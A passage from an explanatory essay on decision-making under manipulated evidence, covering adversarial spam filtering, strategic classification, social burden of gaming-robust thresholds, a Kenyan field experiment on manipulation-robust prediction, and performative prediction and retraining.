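Naveiro and colleagues tested spam filters on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. They trained the filters on three quarters of the emails and simulated attacks on the spam in the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. The filter without a model of the spammer classified 76 percent of messages correctly and missed half the spam, while the filter with one classified 92 percent correctly and missed 18 percent of the spam. They also let the spammer add two words and used two more collections of email, with a faster version of the filter that samples half of the possible original messages.

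| Emails (two added words) | Accuracy, spammer modelled | Accuracy, spammer ignored | Spam missed, modelled | Spam missed, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.90 | 0.72 | 19% | 60% |
| Enron-Spam | 0.82 | 0.53 | 31% | 100% |
| Ling-Spam | 0.96 | 0.80 | 6% | 100% |

In the one-word test, the new filter did better on tampered emails than the ordinary filter did on the untampered originals. Adding a word takes so little effort that spammers alter almost every message. An email that looks like unaltered spam is therefore probably legitimate, so the new filter lets legitimate emails of this kind through.

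These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the simulated spammer's gains and costs matched the averages that the filter assumed. Naveiro and colleagues therefore also varied the spammer's guess at the chance of being caught. Accuracy stayed above 87 percent, and the filter was more robust than one that treated a single guess as certain. When the spammer behaved as assumed, allowing for too much uncertainty made the filter worse. But the spammer only added words in all these tests, and a list of possible original messages can't account for a kind of manipulation that nobody has thought of.

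The method is also slow, because spammers who may change any of n words have 2ⁿ possible manipulations. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) moves the simulated attacks into training so that the classifier can respond quickly in use. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) extends the approach beyond classification and compares defences applied during training with those applied during use. On images of handwritten digits under a strong attack, an undefended model got 6 percent right. Standard adversarial training, which prepares a model for one worst-case attack, reached 14 percent, and training on randomised versions of the attack reached 67 percent. Reasoning back from each altered image to its possible originals, as in the formula, reached 81 percent. But this defence scored only 89 percent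 on untouched images, compared with 96 percent for the undefended model, and it has to keep all the training data available. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applies adversarial risk analysis to a convoy choosing its route during an insurgency, and finds that the traveller gains from modelling the opponent.

### When the rate of faking is unknown

The lender might think it equally likely that 10 percent or 90 percent of the 140 bad applicants without savings forge a statement. For a single applicant, the posterior is then 0.85, the same as if the lender knew that the faking rate was 50 percent. This is because the probability that a bad applicant shows savings is 0.30 + 0.70r, where r is the faking rate, and the average of this expression depends only on the average of r.

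The difference appears when the lender considers all 1,000 applicants together. A lender who knows that the rate is 50 percent can expect about 130 bad applicants to show savings, give or take a dozen. A lender who thinks the rate is either 10 or 90 percent should expect either about 74 or about 186. If each good loan earns $1,000 and each bad one loses $9,000, this second lender will either make $54,000 or lose $954,000 by lending to everyone with savings. The average is a loss of $450,000, the same as with a known rate of 50 percent, but diversification no longer protects the lender, because if one forged statement gets through because forging is common, many others probably do too.

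The lender can also learn about the faking rate from the share of applicants who show savings. At a faking rate of 10 percent, about 79 percent of all applicants show savings, and at 90 percent about 91 percent do. If 90 of the first 100 applicants show savings, the odds in favour of the high rate are about 56 to 1, before any loan comes due. The posterior for an applicant with savings then falls from 0.85 to 0.80. This inference assumes that the share of applicants with real savings hasn't changed. In a good year, more applicants might have the money, which would produce a similar rise.

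### Partial trust, and good news that backfires

Sometimes the evaluator has no detailed model of the forger and only suspects that a source may not be what it seems. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study a person who believes with probability τ that a signal comes from the stated process, σ, and otherwise from some other process, ρ. This person applies Bayes' rule with the likelihood

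$$\tau\,\sigma(s\mid\text{type})+(1-\tau)\,\rho(s\mid\text{type})$$

When someone fully trusts a source, only the likelihood ratio of a signal matters, but under partial trust its rarity matters too, because a surprising signal casts doubt on the source. Noor and Yang give the example of a message asking for money, which is worrying from a relative but looks like a scam from an acquaintance. They prove that if someone's updating can depend on rarity but keeps the other Bayesian properties they list, that person must behave as if following this formula.

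Suppose a lender assigns probability τ = 0.9 to its source being trustworthy, and thinks an untrustworthy source always produces the favourable document, whoever the applicant is. A common document, which 90 percent of good and 30 percent of bad applicants really have, raises the probability of "good" from 0.80 to 0.91, close to the 0.92 that complete trust would give. A glowing letter that only 9 percent of good and 3 percent of bad applicants really have raises it only to 0.85, although the likelihood ratio for a genuine document is 3 in both cases. The letter also lowers the lender's trust in the source from 0.90 to 0.41, because an untrustworthy source would produce it far more often than a trustworthy one.

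An uninformative alternative like this one can weaken good news but never turn it into bad news. Good news backfires when the suspected process favours bad applicants strongly enough, that is, when

$$\tau\,[\sigma(s\mid\text{good})-\sigma(s\mid\text{bad})]<(1-\tau)\,[\rho(s\mid\text{bad})-\rho(s\mid\text{good})]$$

If the untrustworthy process gives the glowing letter to every bad applicant but only 20 percent of good ones, the letter lowers the probability that the applicant is good to 0.76, even though the lender trusts its documents nine times out of ten. The common document would lower that probability only if τ were below about 0.57.

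Noor and Yang hold τ and ρ fixed while the stated process changes. They note that this assumption may fail with a strategic sender, who can change what they send when the announced meaning of a signal changes.

### What paying to apply reveals

Paying for an application reveals something about the applicant's expectations. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023) use this in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* to judge drug trials without assuming prior beliefs about the drug. A company pays C for a trial and earns R if the regulator approves the drug. The regulator approves the drug only if it passes a statistical test that an ineffective drug would pass with probability at most t.

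A company that expects to at least break even must think its chance of approval is C/R or more. No more than t of that chance can come from the possibility that the drug is ineffective and passes by luck. Dividing one by the other gives

$$P(\text{ineffective}\mid\text{approved})\le\frac{tR}{C}$$

This probability is based on the company's own beliefs, which might be wrong, so Bates and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't depend on beliefs. If the companies that run trials at least break even as a group, in expectation, the same limit applies to the expected number of false approvals divided by the expected number of all approvals.

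In their example, a trial costs 1 and approval brings 100. One percent of companies have a promising drug, which works with probability 0.8, and the others know that theirs is ineffective. When t is just below 0.01, only the companies with promising drugs run trials, and about 3 percent of approved drugs are ineffective. At t = 0.01, the others find it worthwhile to run trials too, and that share rises to about 93 percent.

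Bates and colleagues apply the bound to the US Food and Drug Administration, assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. Requiring two successful trials gives t = 0.025², or 0.000625. For a drug worth $1 billion, at most 1.25 percent of approvals should be false, and for one worth $10 billion, at most 12.5 percent. For a drug worth $100 billion, the bound is above 100 percent, so it does not limit the share of false approvals.

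A lender could reason the same way about an application fee. If approval is worth $2,000 to an applicant, the fee is $100 and people who won't repay pass the lender's checks 1 percent of the time, then at most 20 percent of approvals should go to such people. If forgery raises their pass rate to 10 percent, the bound rises to 200 percent, which rules nothing out. So a fee can supplement a check that forgers usually fail, but can't replace it. The fee may also deter good applicants who are short of cash.

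Later work draws more information from the applicant's choices. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), the regulator offers a menu of tests at different prices, and a company's choice reveals more about its beliefs. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) deals with companies that experiment in stages and decide when to stop.

### Learning only from the cases one investigates

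To learn the faking rate from experience, an evaluator has to find out who faked. Insurers usually find out only for the claims they investigate, which tend to be the ones that already look suspicious. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) ask when an insurer can update as if it had picked those claims at random.

They prove that it can under two conditions. First, given a claim's recorded features, whether it is fraudulent must not depend on earlier claims. Second, the insurer must choose what to investigate using only what it has already observed. The probability of choosing a particular claim is then the same whatever the true pattern of fraud, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule.

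The second condition fails when adjusters act on hunches they don't record. Suppose 100 claims look identical on file and 10 are fraudulent. An adjuster whose hunches are better than chance investigates 20 of them, including 6 of the frauds. The insurer's data then show a fraud rate of 30 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. Gaming can break the first condition, because fraudsters who notice which claims get investigated will change the claims they file next.

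Even when the insurer can ignore the selection, it may not learn how much each feature of a claim contributes to fraud. Revelas and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 investigations each, using claims with two features that each had a true weight of 1. An insurer that always investigated the highest-scoring claim kept choosing claims with both features at their maximum. From these it could learn only the sum of the two weights, so it could not distinguish weights of 1 and 1 from weights of 2 and 0, and its estimates settled on wrong values. When the insurer instead chose claims at random, with probability proportional to each claim's predicted chance of fraud, its estimates approached the true weights. Revelas and colleagues have not yet proved that this works in general.

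Random investigation sometimes passes over the most suspicious claim, which is a serious drawback when investigators are few. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that works under such a limit at Amazon. The system combines several risk scores in an adversarial setting and decides which orders to send to human investigators.

### Where the probabilities come from

One objection is that the evaluator may be making up its probabilities about the manipulator. Banks and colleagues concede that the forecast of the opponent's action is the hardest part to obtain. When past cases are available, they suggest starting with a few imaginary observations that express the evaluator's prior and adding the real ones to the count. A lender that starts with one imaginary forger and one imaginary non-forger, and then finds 4 forgers among 20 bad applicants without savings, estimates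 a faking rate of 5/22, or 23 percent. Had it started with ten of each, it would estimate 35 percent. The posterior for an applicant with savings is 0.89 under the first prior and 0.87 under the second, so the choice of prior matters little here.

Without a history, the evaluator has to reason from the opponent's incentives, which depend on what the opponent expects the evaluator to do. This reasoning can go on forever ("I think that they think that I think"). Banks and colleagues would stop where the evaluator's information runs out and spread the remaining probability evenly. They cite studies finding that people rarely reason more than two levels deep, which makes the regress manageable. An even spread is still an assumption, and the evaluator should check how much the result depends on it.

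The lender can do this by finding the faking rate at which its decision changes. With its cutoff of 0.90, it lends to applicants with savings only if the faking rate is below one in seven. Two analysts who put the rate at 30 and 80 percent don't need to settle their disagreement, because both would refuse the loan. If their estimates are 10 and 20 percent, the decision depends on which estimate is right, and the lender would do better to pay for an audit.

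It isn't safe to assume the worst about manipulators. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) warns that many models allow a perfect adversary, whose data look exactly like legitimate data. Real spam and fraudulent transactions are unlikely to be that good, so a classifier trained against a perfect adversary performs worse. Similarly, if the lender assumes that every bad applicant forges a statement, it will conclude that people without savings are certain to repay, and lend to all of them. If in fact only a tenth of bad applicants forge, just 39 percent of the people without savings are good. If the lender gives even a 10 percent probability to the lower forging rate, its estimate of the chance that someone without savings will repay falls from 1.00 to 0.86, and it would turn them away.

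## Setting the rule in anticipation of applicants' responses

A lender that forecasts the faking rate still treats it as a fact about applicants, although the rate depends partly on the lender's own rule. The lender can instead work out how applicants would respond to each rule it might announce, and announce the one that gives the best decisions after they respond. This is strategic classification as Hardt and colleagues first formulated it.

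### The game

Hardt and colleagues describe a game between Jury, the evaluator, and Contestant, who stands for all the applicants. Jury moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives every file the value 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant sees the rule and can turn a file x into another file y at a cost c(x, y), which both players know. Contestant's best response is the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, so a rejected applicant will switch to an accepted file if the cost is below 2.

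Write Δ(x) for the file that an applicant with original file x ends up submitting, and h(x) for the correct decision about that applicant. Jury's payoff is the share of correct decisions:

$$P\big[h(x)=f(\Delta(x))\big]$$

The correct decision depends on the original file, so any change an applicant makes to it is pure manipulation. Economists call a game in which one side commits to a move before the other responds a *Stackelberg* game. Hardt and colleagues call the highest payoff Jury can reach the *strategic maximum*, and it may be well below 100 percent. They also point out that the two sides are not enemies, unlike those in the early work on spam filters, because a college and a good student both gain when the student is admitted.

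### Raising the bar

Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1, applicants are spread evenly along it, and those at 0.5 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and raising the feature costs 5 per unit, so applicants will raise it by at most 0.2. If the evaluator sets the threshold at 0.5, everyone who starts at 0.3 or above will get in, including unqualified people who make up a fifth of all applicants. If it sets the threshold at 0.7, only people who start at 0.5 or above will reach it. Every decision is then correct, although the evaluator still can't tell who manipulated the feature.

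This threshold is consistent with Bayes' rule given applicants' responses, so it is a fixed point. A fifth of all applicants now show exactly 0.7, and all of them are qualified. Nobody shows anything between 0.5 and 0.7, and everyone below 0.5 is unqualified.

The qualified people between 0.5 and 0.7 have more reason to complain. They make up two fifths of the qualified, and proving that they are qualified costs them, on average, half of what acceptance is worth. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *social burden* for the average cost that a qualified person must bear to be accepted.

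| Threshold | Unqualified people accepted, as a share of all applicants | Social burden per qualified person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0.20 |

Milli and colleagues find that this trade-off is general: an institution that makes its rule more robust to gaming also increases the social burden. In the example, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 removes half of the errors for a quarter of the burden, so an evaluator who cares about applicants' costs might stop there. Applicants' total spending is the same at 0.5 and 0.7, since in both cases a fifth of them spend 0.5 on average, but the spending shifts from unqualified applicants at the lower threshold to qualified ones at the higher.

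### When some people pay more than others

A second group in this example is as large and as well qualified as the first, but its members pay 10 per unit, perhaps because they can't afford a tutor or an accountant. They can therefore move only 0.1. With a threshold of 0.7, those who start between 0.5 and 0.6 can't reach it, so the evaluator rejects 20 percent of the group's qualified members. With a threshold of 0.6, the evaluator classifies everyone in this group correctly but accepts unqualified people from the first group.

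Anywhere between 0.6 and 0.7, a higher threshold removes as many errors from the first group as it adds to the second. The total stays the same, and the evaluator's stakes determine who suffers. A lender that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one would choose 0.7, and all the errors would fall on qualified people with high costs. The social burden, including the costs rejected people would have had to bear, is also unequal. It is 0.05 in the first group and 0.10 in the second at a threshold of 0.6, and 0.20 and 0.40 at 0.7. Milli and colleagues find that this gap tends to widen as an institution defends itself against gaming.

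*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2019) finds the same pattern of errors, with wrongful rejections in the high-cost group and wrongful acceptances in the other. It also finds that subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. In the example, suppose the high-cost group makes up 60 percent of applicants and the evaluator counts all errors equally, so it sets the threshold at 0.6. A subsidy then cuts the group's cost from 10 to 5 per unit, and the evaluator responds by raising the threshold to 0.7. A qualified member of the group at 0.55 now pays 0.75 instead of 0.50, and one at 0.65 pays 0.25 instead of nothing. In the other group, qualified people also pay more, and unqualified people between 0.4 and 0.5 no longer get in. No applicant gains, while the evaluator no longer makes any errors.

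Separate thresholds would solve the problem if the evaluator could see who belongs to which group and the law allowed it to use that information. With a single threshold of 0.7, the files between 0.5 and 0.6 all come from qualified people who lacked the means to reach it, so by Bayes' rule the evaluator should now accept them. But if it did, unqualified people would start aiming for the same range. The threshold therefore works only if the evaluator sticks to it. Hidden differences in gaming ability are also the main reason some economists want evaluators to commit to using manipulable data less.

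### Drawing the threshold at random

The evaluator can also avoid imposing a burden by making the threshold uncertain. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) defines a randomised threshold classifier as a probability distribution over thresholds. An ordinary threshold is the special case where all the probability is on one value.

Suppose the evaluator draws the threshold uniformly from 0.4 to 0.6, and applicants know this but don't see the result. Raising the feature by 0.1 within that range raises the chance of acceptance by 0.5, which leaves applicants in the first group no better or worse off. If applicants don't change the feature when they have nothing to gain, as Hardt and colleagues assume, then nobody manipulates it. The evaluator wrongly accepts 2.5 percent of all applicants and wrongly rejects another 2.5 percent. This is better than a fixed threshold of 0.6,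 which produces errors for 10 percent of the first group and also imposes a burden. The second group has even less reason to raise the feature, so the evaluator rejects 5 percent of the qualified applicants in each group.

But this rule is sensitive to errors in the assumed cost of moving. If moving actually costs the first group 4 per unit, everyone between 0.35 and 0.6 will move to 0.6, where acceptance is certain, and the rule will accept unqualified people amounting to 15 percent of the group. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would reduce that to 5 percent. Two applicants with identical files may also get different answers, which is hard to explain to the one who is rejected.

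The result also depends on when applicants learn the draw. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes models in which applicants respond before seeing the chosen rule from models in which they respond after. It focuses on the second kind, for an evaluator who learns from applicants arriving one at a time. In the example, revealing the draw before applicants respond would bring back all the gaming, and wrongful acceptances in the first group would average 20 percent, as they do with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

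### Several features

With several features, the evaluator has to anticipate which of them each applicant will change. Hardt and colleagues show that this is manageable when costs are *separable*, meaning that

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\;c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}$$

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same, and every file has a price. A household that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for the extra 50. If a year of account history costs 3 to fake and a reference letter costs 1, a file with two years and four letters costs 10. Anyone who can afford an accepted file can also afford the cheapest one. Accepting every file that costs at least that much therefore lets in nobody new, so the evaluator only has to choose a minimum price.

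Their algorithm computes the price of each past file and considers setting the minimum price about 2 above each of these, because an applicant will pay up to 2. For each possible minimum, it counts how many past applicants the evaluator would misjudge if everyone who could afford to reach that minimum did so, and it picks the minimum with the fewest errors. With enough past files, the result comes as close to the strategic maximum as the evaluator likes. This holds even if the true pattern of who is qualified is too complicated for ordinary machine learning to find efficiently. The evaluator couldn't use such a pattern anyway, because applicants can change their files to move across its fine details.

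Under the cost formula, only the total price matters, so an applicant can trade a year of account history for three letters at no cost. That makes some sense for a spammer, whose cost is the revenue lost by sending a weaker message, but a borrower can't sell account history. The guarantee is also relative to the strategic maximum. If only account history predicts repayment, a rule that has to use total price may be the best available and still be poor. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, extend the idea to some cases where a change in features can also change the outcome. They find that for linear rules the applicants' responses still amount to a shift of the boundary, and give a formula for it.

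For general costs the problem becomes much harder. Accepting one file lets in everyone who can reach it, qualified or not, so whether to accept it depends on which other files the evaluator accepts. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known ones. Their proof needs only two costs, 1.5 and 2.5, which are just below and just above the gain from acceptance. The problem stays hard even when the evaluator knows the correct decision for every member of the population. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, is intractable under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

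These results describe the worst case. Any cost function on a finite set of files is the minimum of several separable ones. For example, an applicant who can either forge a statement or borrow the money picks whichever costs less. Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to this case, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of separable functions, so it is practical only when there are few.

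They tested the simple version on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They used three rough levels to rate how much of a burden it would be for a spammer to change each of 15 features. Adding words is a small burden, for example, while gaining followers or removing a link is a large one. The simulated spammers responded to different burdens from the ones the algorithm assumed, but the classifier still beat a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming.

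### Applicants who don't calculate

The threshold of 0.7 also assumes that applicants weigh gains and costs correctly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) replaces this assumption with prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and misjudge probabilities. If costs feel twice as large as gains, a price of 5 per unit works like a price of 10. Applicants then move only 0.1, and a threshold of 0.7 rejects 20 percent of the qualified. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) lists other alternatives to the exact best response, including applicants who make random errors, improve their file step by step or plan for future rounds.

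To choose among these models, an evaluator needs evidence as well as reasoning. It can measure how much people change their behavior when a rule rewards them for doing so, and the measurement will include the effects of any mistakes they make.

### Measuring the costs in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, did this with real people. They consider rules that set an amount, such as a credit limit, equal to α + β′x, where x is the list of features, β is the list of weights and α is a constant. Each person has a natural behaviour x̄, and the cost of departing from it grows with the square of the distance. With one feature, this cost is ½c(x − x̄)². One more unit then brings the person β and costs c(x − x̄), so they stop after moving β/c. With several features, the costs form a matrix C, and the response is

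$$x^*=\bar x+C^{-1}\beta$$

Ordinary regression chooses α and β to fit the right decision y to natural behaviour. The robust estimator fits it to the behaviour that the rule will produce:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;E\Big[\big(y-\alpha-\beta'(\bar x+C^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big]$$

The weights appear twice because each one determines how much a feature counts and also gives people a reason to change that feature. If everyone has the same costs, everyone's score shifts by the same amount and the constant α accounts for the shift, much as the threshold of 0.7 accounted for a shift of 0.2. The weights need to change only if costs differ between people.

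Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which a random half of the population can manipulate ten times as easily as the rest. Ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 before people responded and about 4,200 afterwards. Retraining swung between good and bad rules and had not settled after 1,000 rounds, when its error was still above 1,000. The robust rule had an error of 7. The researchers chose the simulation's parameters to show how large the damage can be.

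For the field experiment, 1,557 people in Nairobi installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones. Digital lenders in Kenya set credit limits from similar data, and people game them. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals, then took $30,000 in a day. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to traits that the app predicted, such as income.

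They first measured how hard it was for people to manipulate each behaviour. In some weeks the app offered participants a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, and in other weeks it offered no incentive. A reward of one cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week, though with a wide margin of error. A reward of one cent for each person called during working hours raised that number by only 0.5. People found it easier to change how many calls they made than how many they received. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found manipulation about 9 percent easier than the rest did. Much larger differences between people had no visible source. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

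A lender usually sees each applicant only once, so Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeated the estimation many times in an online appendix, using one randomly chosen rewarded week per person. On average, they got almost the same costs. The appendix also supports the assumption that people respond in proportion to the reward, except that they seemed to react less to penalties.

In the second phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. Participants faced either a robust rule or a standard one fitted with LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful features. The standard income rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11, and replaced texts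 received with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

Some participants learned only which trait the app rewarded, while others also saw the weights and a calculator for their earnings. The response formula predicts that a typical person who sees the weights of the standard income rule will send about 11 fewer texts. The measured drop was about 17, with a standard error of 11, which is consistent with the formula but also with little or no response. Across all the traits, people who saw the weights changed their behaviour in the rewarded direction in 75 percent of cases. Those who didn't see them did so in only 39 percent, so most of their changes were in the opposite direction.

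### What publishing the rule cost

The researchers compared each payment with the amount the person's true trait warranted. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) across all traits.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants don't see the weights | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants see the weights | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23 percent. Publishing the robust rule instead left error only 9.3 percent higher than under the secret standard rule. The robust rule's error was 11 percent higher when published than when secret. When both rules were published, the robust rule's error was 11 percent smaller than the standard rule's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). For income alone, the difference was not statistically significant.

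The percentages differ between versions of the paper. The July 2023 version, titled *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, put the losses from publishing the rule at 17 and 6 percent. The August 2026 appendix gives the same error values as the table, so the figures of 23 and 9.3 percent still hold.

But the appendix also gives results without the participants whom the researchers had earlier rewarded for one of the behaviours in the rule. In this sample, the standard rule's error was $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when published, and the robust rule's was $4.41 and $4.11. Publication no longer seems to increase the error. The figures for the secret rules are imprecise, and leaving out 189 of 1,344 observations could not raise a simple average this much, so a few small groups probably count heavily in the results. Once the weights are public, the robust rule's error is still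 lower, by 12 percent. I would trust that result more than either estimate of how much publication raises the error.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers chose traits for which the two rules differed noticeably, and acknowledge that such traits may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income or intelligence, so neither rule was a good predictor even without manipulation. The model also predicted an error of $7.78 for the published standard rule, far above the actual $4.64, although its forecast for the robust rule was close. Björkegren and colleagues infer that the method works by avoiding weights that encourage manipulation, and that the evaluator may not need to know the costs precisely.

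A survey gives this some support. The researchers asked 171 people, most of them online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The guesses implied that faking a text costs about 100 times as much as it did in the experiment, and guessed and measured costs had a correlation of only 0.30 across behaviours. Even so, the model predicts that an income rule built on these guesses would achieve about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs allow. The guesses brought no improvement for intelligence.

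A lender that can't run an experiment could therefore start from rough guesses and correct them as it learns. When it measures how hard the rule is to game, though, it should be careful about whom it studies. The participants in Nairobi were ordinary phone users who changed their habits for a week to earn a few dollars. Someone who has 30 SIM cards and plans not to repay can game the rule far more easily, and is unlikely to sign up for the study.

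## Committing to use manipulable data less than Bayes' rule recommends

A lender that can forecast exactly how much gaming its rule will provoke can still misjudge individual applicants, because it can't see who finds gaming easy. A high bank balance may belong to a careful saver or to someone whose brother supplied the money. Frankel and Kartik argue that the lender should then commit to a rule that reacts to the balance less strongly than the evidence warrants. Rewarding a high balance less reduces gaming, which makes the balance a better guide to who will repay.

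### A rule with one weight

In their model, an applicant shows the feature

$$x=\eta+m\beta\gamma$$

Here the applicant's type, η, is also the value the feature x would take if the applicant had no reason to manipulate it, and γ is the applicant's gaming ability. The lender puts weight β on the feature, so its decision, such as a credit limit, is βx plus a constant. Anything that makes gaming easier or more rewarding for everybody is captured by m. The formula follows if raising the feature by b costs the applicant b²/(2mγ), the same kind of quadratic cost as in the Kenyan study.

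The lender wants the credit limit to match the type, and its loss is the squared difference between the two. The constant corrects for the average amount of gaming, so gaming causes errors only because γ varies.

Write η̂ for the best linear estimate of η from x, given how applicants behave under the rule. If the traits are normally distributed, this is the mean of the lender's posterior. The average loss then has two parts:

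$$E[(Y-\eta)^2]=E[(\hat\eta-\eta)^2]+E[(Y-\hat\eta)^2]$$

The first part is the information that gaming destroys. The second is misallocation, the loss from making a decision Y that differs from the best estimate. A lender that always follows its posterior has no misallocation.

In the simplest case, η and γ are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, and m is 1. With the best constant, the total loss is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

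| Rule | Weight β | Lost information | Misallocation | Total loss | Weight the resulting data justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Committed | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 | 0.74 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.68 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The naive lender has only seen honest data, in which x equals η, so it sets β to 1. Half of the variation in x then comes from gaming, and the lender loses as much as if it had given everyone the same limit. At the fixed point, the lender uses the same weight that a regression on the resulting data would give. The committed rule has a smaller loss than the fixed point, even though a regression on the data it produces would give a weight of 0.74.

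Lowering the weight β from its fixed-point value of 0.682 to 0.650 makes applicants game less, which reduces information loss by 0.021 and raises misallocation by only 0.004. A cut half as large reduces information loss by 0.010 and raises misallocation by 0.001, about half and a quarter as much. In economists' terms, the gain is first-order and the loss is second-order. Misallocation is at its minimum of zero at the fixed point, where its curve is flat, so small departures barely increase it. Information loss is still rising with β at that point, so even a small reduction in β helps.

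Commitment changes how much credit the lender grants, but the lender's beliefs still follow Bayes' rule. Under the committed rule, the lender correctly estimates that an applicant whose feature is $1,000 above the average should get a limit $740 above the average, but it grants a limit only $590 above it. If it regularly granted the extra $740, applicants would come to expect that and game more, and the estimate would no longer be correct.

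Applicants also benefit, because their spending on gaming is proportional to β² and so falls by a quarter when the lender moves from the fixed point to the committed rule. Frankel and Kartik do not count this saving in the lender's loss. A government that cares about citizens' costs would lower the weight further.

The improvement in accuracy is modest here. When type and gaming ability are uncorrelated, it stays below about 10 percent of the loss for any m and any variances. It can be much larger when the worst applicants game the most. Frankel and Kartik give the example of online sellers who skimp on quality and also buy fake reviews. In the extreme case, each extra point of quality goes with slightly more than a quarter of a point less of mγ. The weight at the fixed point is then about 4, at which fake reviews cancel the true differences and all sellers look nearly alike. At a weight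 of 2, fake reviews hide only half of each difference, so doubling the remaining half recovers the sellers' quality almost perfectly.

The advice can also reverse when gaming ability is itself valuable. A college, for example, may value skill at preparing for a test because it helps in later courses. With m = 1 and no correlation, Frankel and Kartik's formula implies that the college should react to test scores more strongly than at the fixed point once gaming ability makes up more than 38 percent of what it wants to measure.

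### Where retraining leads

A lender that refits its model to fresh data every few months might hope to find the best rule without committing to anything. Perdomo and colleagues define two standards for judging the result. Write θ for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that people produce when the lender uses that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on a file z. A model is *performatively stable* or *performatively optimal* if, respectively,

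$$\theta_{S}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;E_{z\sim D(\theta_{S})}\,\ell(z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{O}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is stable if retraining it on the data people produce in response to it gives the same model. A model is optimal if it performs best once people have responded to it, and this is the model Jury looks for in the game of Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. In the example above, 0.68 is stable and 0.59 is optimal.

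Perdomo and colleagues' exact condition for retraining to settle on a single stable model is

$$\varepsilon<\frac{a}{b}$$

Here ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit, a is the minimum curvature of the error as a function of the parameters, and b limits how fast the slope of the error changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εb/a. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that even when this factor is below 1, retraining only gets closer and closer to the stable model, so in practice people stop once the updates are small.

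The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender with data on 18,357 borrowers who could manipulate three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Only ε = 0.01 met the condition, but retraining also settled within a few rounds at other small values of ε and failed to settle at large ones.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, we can find the exact limit. If applicants have responded to a weight β, a regression of type on the feature gives the new weight

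$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{1+k\beta^2},\qquad k=\frac{m^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\gamma)}{\mathrm{Var}(\eta)}$$

With k = 1, a lender that starts with the naive weight of 1 changes it to 0.50, then 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight approaches 0.68. Near the fixed point β, each round multiplies the remaining error by −2(1 − β), so the error shrinks only if β is above one half, which is true when k is below 4.

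When k is above 4, the weight eventually alternates between two values that add up to 1. At k = 9 these are 0.87 and 0.13. With Var(η) = 1, the lender loses 5.24 in each round with the high weight and 0.76 in each round with the low weight, an average of 3.00 per round. It would lose 1.00 per round if it ignored the data.

The lender can prevent this by retraining more cautiously. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists methods that add a penalty to slow retraining. If the lender moves only halfway to the new weight each time, then at k = 9 the weight goes from 0.87 to 0.50 and then to 0.40, where it stays. This is the fixed point, and its loss is 0.596. Slower retraining does not lead to the best committed weight, which is one third and has a loss of 0.556.

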